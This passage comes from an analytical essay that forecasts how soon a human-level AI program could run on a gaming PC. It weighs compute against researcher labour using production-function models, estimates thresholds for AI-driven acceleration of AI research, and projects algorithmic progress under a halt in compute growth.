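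The starting point is also uncertain. The Metaculus median is nearly four years old and predates most of the recent progress in language models. If a newer figure is ten times lower, the reduction takes about two years less at the threefold rate and five and a half years less at the 1.5-fold rate.

Metaculus asks about a program five years after its first demonstration. At the threefold rate, a gaming PC would become human-level about 12 years after the first human-level system, or about 24 years at the 1.5-fold rate. Byrnes expects three years to be enough once the method is widely known. Small language models have recently trailed the leading ones by only 6 to 12 months on tests, though large teacher models helped them.

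### Giving compute first place

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate. To judge whether it will, forecasters need to know what drives it. Carl Shulman recommends that they consider compute, human labour and time, but give compute the most weight. His main reason is that the computation available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. More computation also improves software indirectly, as Hanson argued.

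A critic replied that a constant number of researchers keeps finding better algorithms, so slow growth in their number doesn't show that they contributed little. Shulman accepts that the effects of two inputs that always grow together can't be separated from their history alone. He relies instead on experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and on events such as the end of rapid growth in processor speed. He concludes from these that hardware accounts for the larger share of progress.

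The experiments don't all support this. Hardware did far more than software to match the chess champion program of 1995, but software did more for Stockfish between 2013 and 2021, and the two contributed about equally in the SAT experiment. Shulman's case is stronger if one credits hardware with the software improvements it made possible, but how many it made possible is the question in dispute.

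His approach implies that the chance of human-level AI should be highest in the years when companies are rapidly increasing their computing power, because the growth in each of those years covers a large part of the plausible range of computing requirements. If growth slows, the chance per year should fall. This forecast mostly concerns the first human-level system on any machine, and gives little guidance on how far programmers could later shrink the program.

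### Researchers and experiments

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and researchers' labour L into an effective research effort F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).) The efficiency of algorithms, A, then improves at the rate

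dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, a given percentage improvement gets harder to achieve as algorithms get better. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

Suppose that compute stays fixed while labour grows, with both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight.

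| Labour | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 35 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 330 | 32 | 1.998 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, more thought can always make up for a lack of computation, but if σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the effort.

The formula also covers a programmer who has ideas but no computer for experiments. With K at zero, effort is still about a third of what it was with both inputs at 1 if σ is 2.58, but it is zero if σ is 1 or below. So a high elasticity would support the view that thought alone can find the program, and a low one would contradict it. But nobody has estimated σ from researchers without computers. Whitfill and Wu's data come from four of the world's best-equipped laboratories, so applying their results to a programmer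 without a computer goes far beyond what they observed.

The two estimates, 2.58 counting all operations equally and about zero counting experiments near full scale, come from the same companies over the same years. Compute per employee rose, as did compute's share of research budgets. The first estimate is high because the price of an operation fell relative to wages, and a company that spends a larger share on something as it gets cheaper is using it to replace other things. The second is low because models grew so quickly that the price of one near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies that devote more of their budget to something despite its rising price apparently can't do without it.

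Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both estimates. The data for the first are better, but taking the size of the companies' models into account changes its result, which should not happen if the first model is right. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it would make computation and labour complements rather than substitutes, the distinction that matters most in their theory. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every version.

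Even the second estimate is less discouraging for a gaming PC, which can only run programs up to a fixed size. This doesn't hold if the only way to build a small program is to build a large one first and learn from it.

### AI programs as researchers

AI programs that do research could supply labour far faster than companies can hire people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI programs reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. As algorithms improve, the same computers can run more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms further.

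Progress then speeds up if the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ), are above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all research work, and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The 3,000-fold reduction would then take between nine months and two years, instead of 7 to 19 years.

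The need to run experiments could slow AI progress. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, if σ is below 1, a growing AI workforce with a fixed supply of research compute can cause explosive growth only if φ is above 1. But then human researchers alone would eventually have caused an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues say the evidence that experiments would slow progress is mixed, because it is unclear how well small experiments predict what works in the largest models. The longest training runs also currently take three months or more.

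People still do part of the research, so acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It estimates that research sustains its own acceleration if

r × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times more efficient. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation sets r to 1. The threshold is then an increase in research effort of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. The fourfold figure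 is probably too high, so the true effect per point is likely even further below the threshold, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that it will rise.

The threshold is sensitive to r. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the range Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to between 13% and 8%. If it is 8%, even the 9% would be enough. The available estimates therefore can't rule out that the acceleration has begun, although the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, which counts against it.

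Better AI can help research by doing the same work with less computation or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately but deliberately leaves out any limit from training or experiments, so its results apply only if computation is not the bottleneck.

If AI systems doing research find a human-level program that runs on a gaming PC, heavy computation will have come first, because those systems run in data centres. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding programs had grown 100-fold in six months. But finding the program this way wouldn't prove that the computation was necessary, since the AI systems might find a short idea that a person could also have had.

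### If computing power stops growing

Suppose the world kept replacing worn-out computers but never built faster ones or added to their number. Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's claims about hardware would be unaffected, since the machines they have in mind are already on sale. In Byrnes's scenario, a small group could still discover the method and train the program on existing PCs. Moravec's view implies that AI research would slow badly, as he thought it had while researchers were stuck at 1 MIPS. Shulman would expect a lower but nonzero chance of success each year.

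Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make a more exact prediction about the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to research. From this assumption and the steady growth of both compute and task length from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, so does task length. If compute stops growing, task length eventually stops growing exponentially.

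To test the theory, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with training compute in roughly straight lines with similar slopes, as the theory requires, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They do not regard this result as decisive, and it tests only the link between training compute and ability, not the assumption that research depends on compute alone.

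Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, the theory predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the predicted delay is seven years.

Progress would continue after compute stopped growing, because researchers could still experiment with the computers they had. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experimental compute and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that experimental compute and efficiency both triple every year, which makes β equal to λ, and that compute then stays constant. After t more years, efficiency is (1 + 1.1βt)^(1/β) times its value when compute stopped growing.

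| Effect of doubling experimental compute on the speed of progress | Gain in efficiency after ten years without growth | Time for a 3,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19% faster (λ = 0.25) | 200-fold | 23 years |
| 41% faster (λ = 0.5) | 42-fold | 98 years |
| Twice as fast (λ = 1) | 12-fold | 2,700 years |

If compute keeps growing, the same equation gives a 3,000-fold gain in seven years and a 59,000-fold gain in ten. All three rows fit the same history of tripling, so we can't tell from the past trend alone how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Yudkowsky's figure of a hundred to a thousand years would not be surprising if the true values were between those in the last two rows.

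More researchers could soften the effect. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which labour and compute both contribute, with an elasticity of 1. If the two have equal weight and the number of researchers continues to triple each year, algorithms still improve 1.7-fold annually and the 3,000-fold gain takes about 15 years. But companies can't triple their human staff for long, and AI researchers would have to share the fixed supply of computers with the experiments. Giving AI researchers more of those computers could keep progress going if the elasticity is 2.58, but if it is near zero, the researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

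An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough training compute to use them. Capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case a home computer, with T far below A, would have stopped benefiting from better algorithms long ago. In practice, small language models have kept benefiting, and the training compute they need has fallen by about a third every year. Even in the extreme case, a home computer could still run a program that a data centre had trained before the halt.
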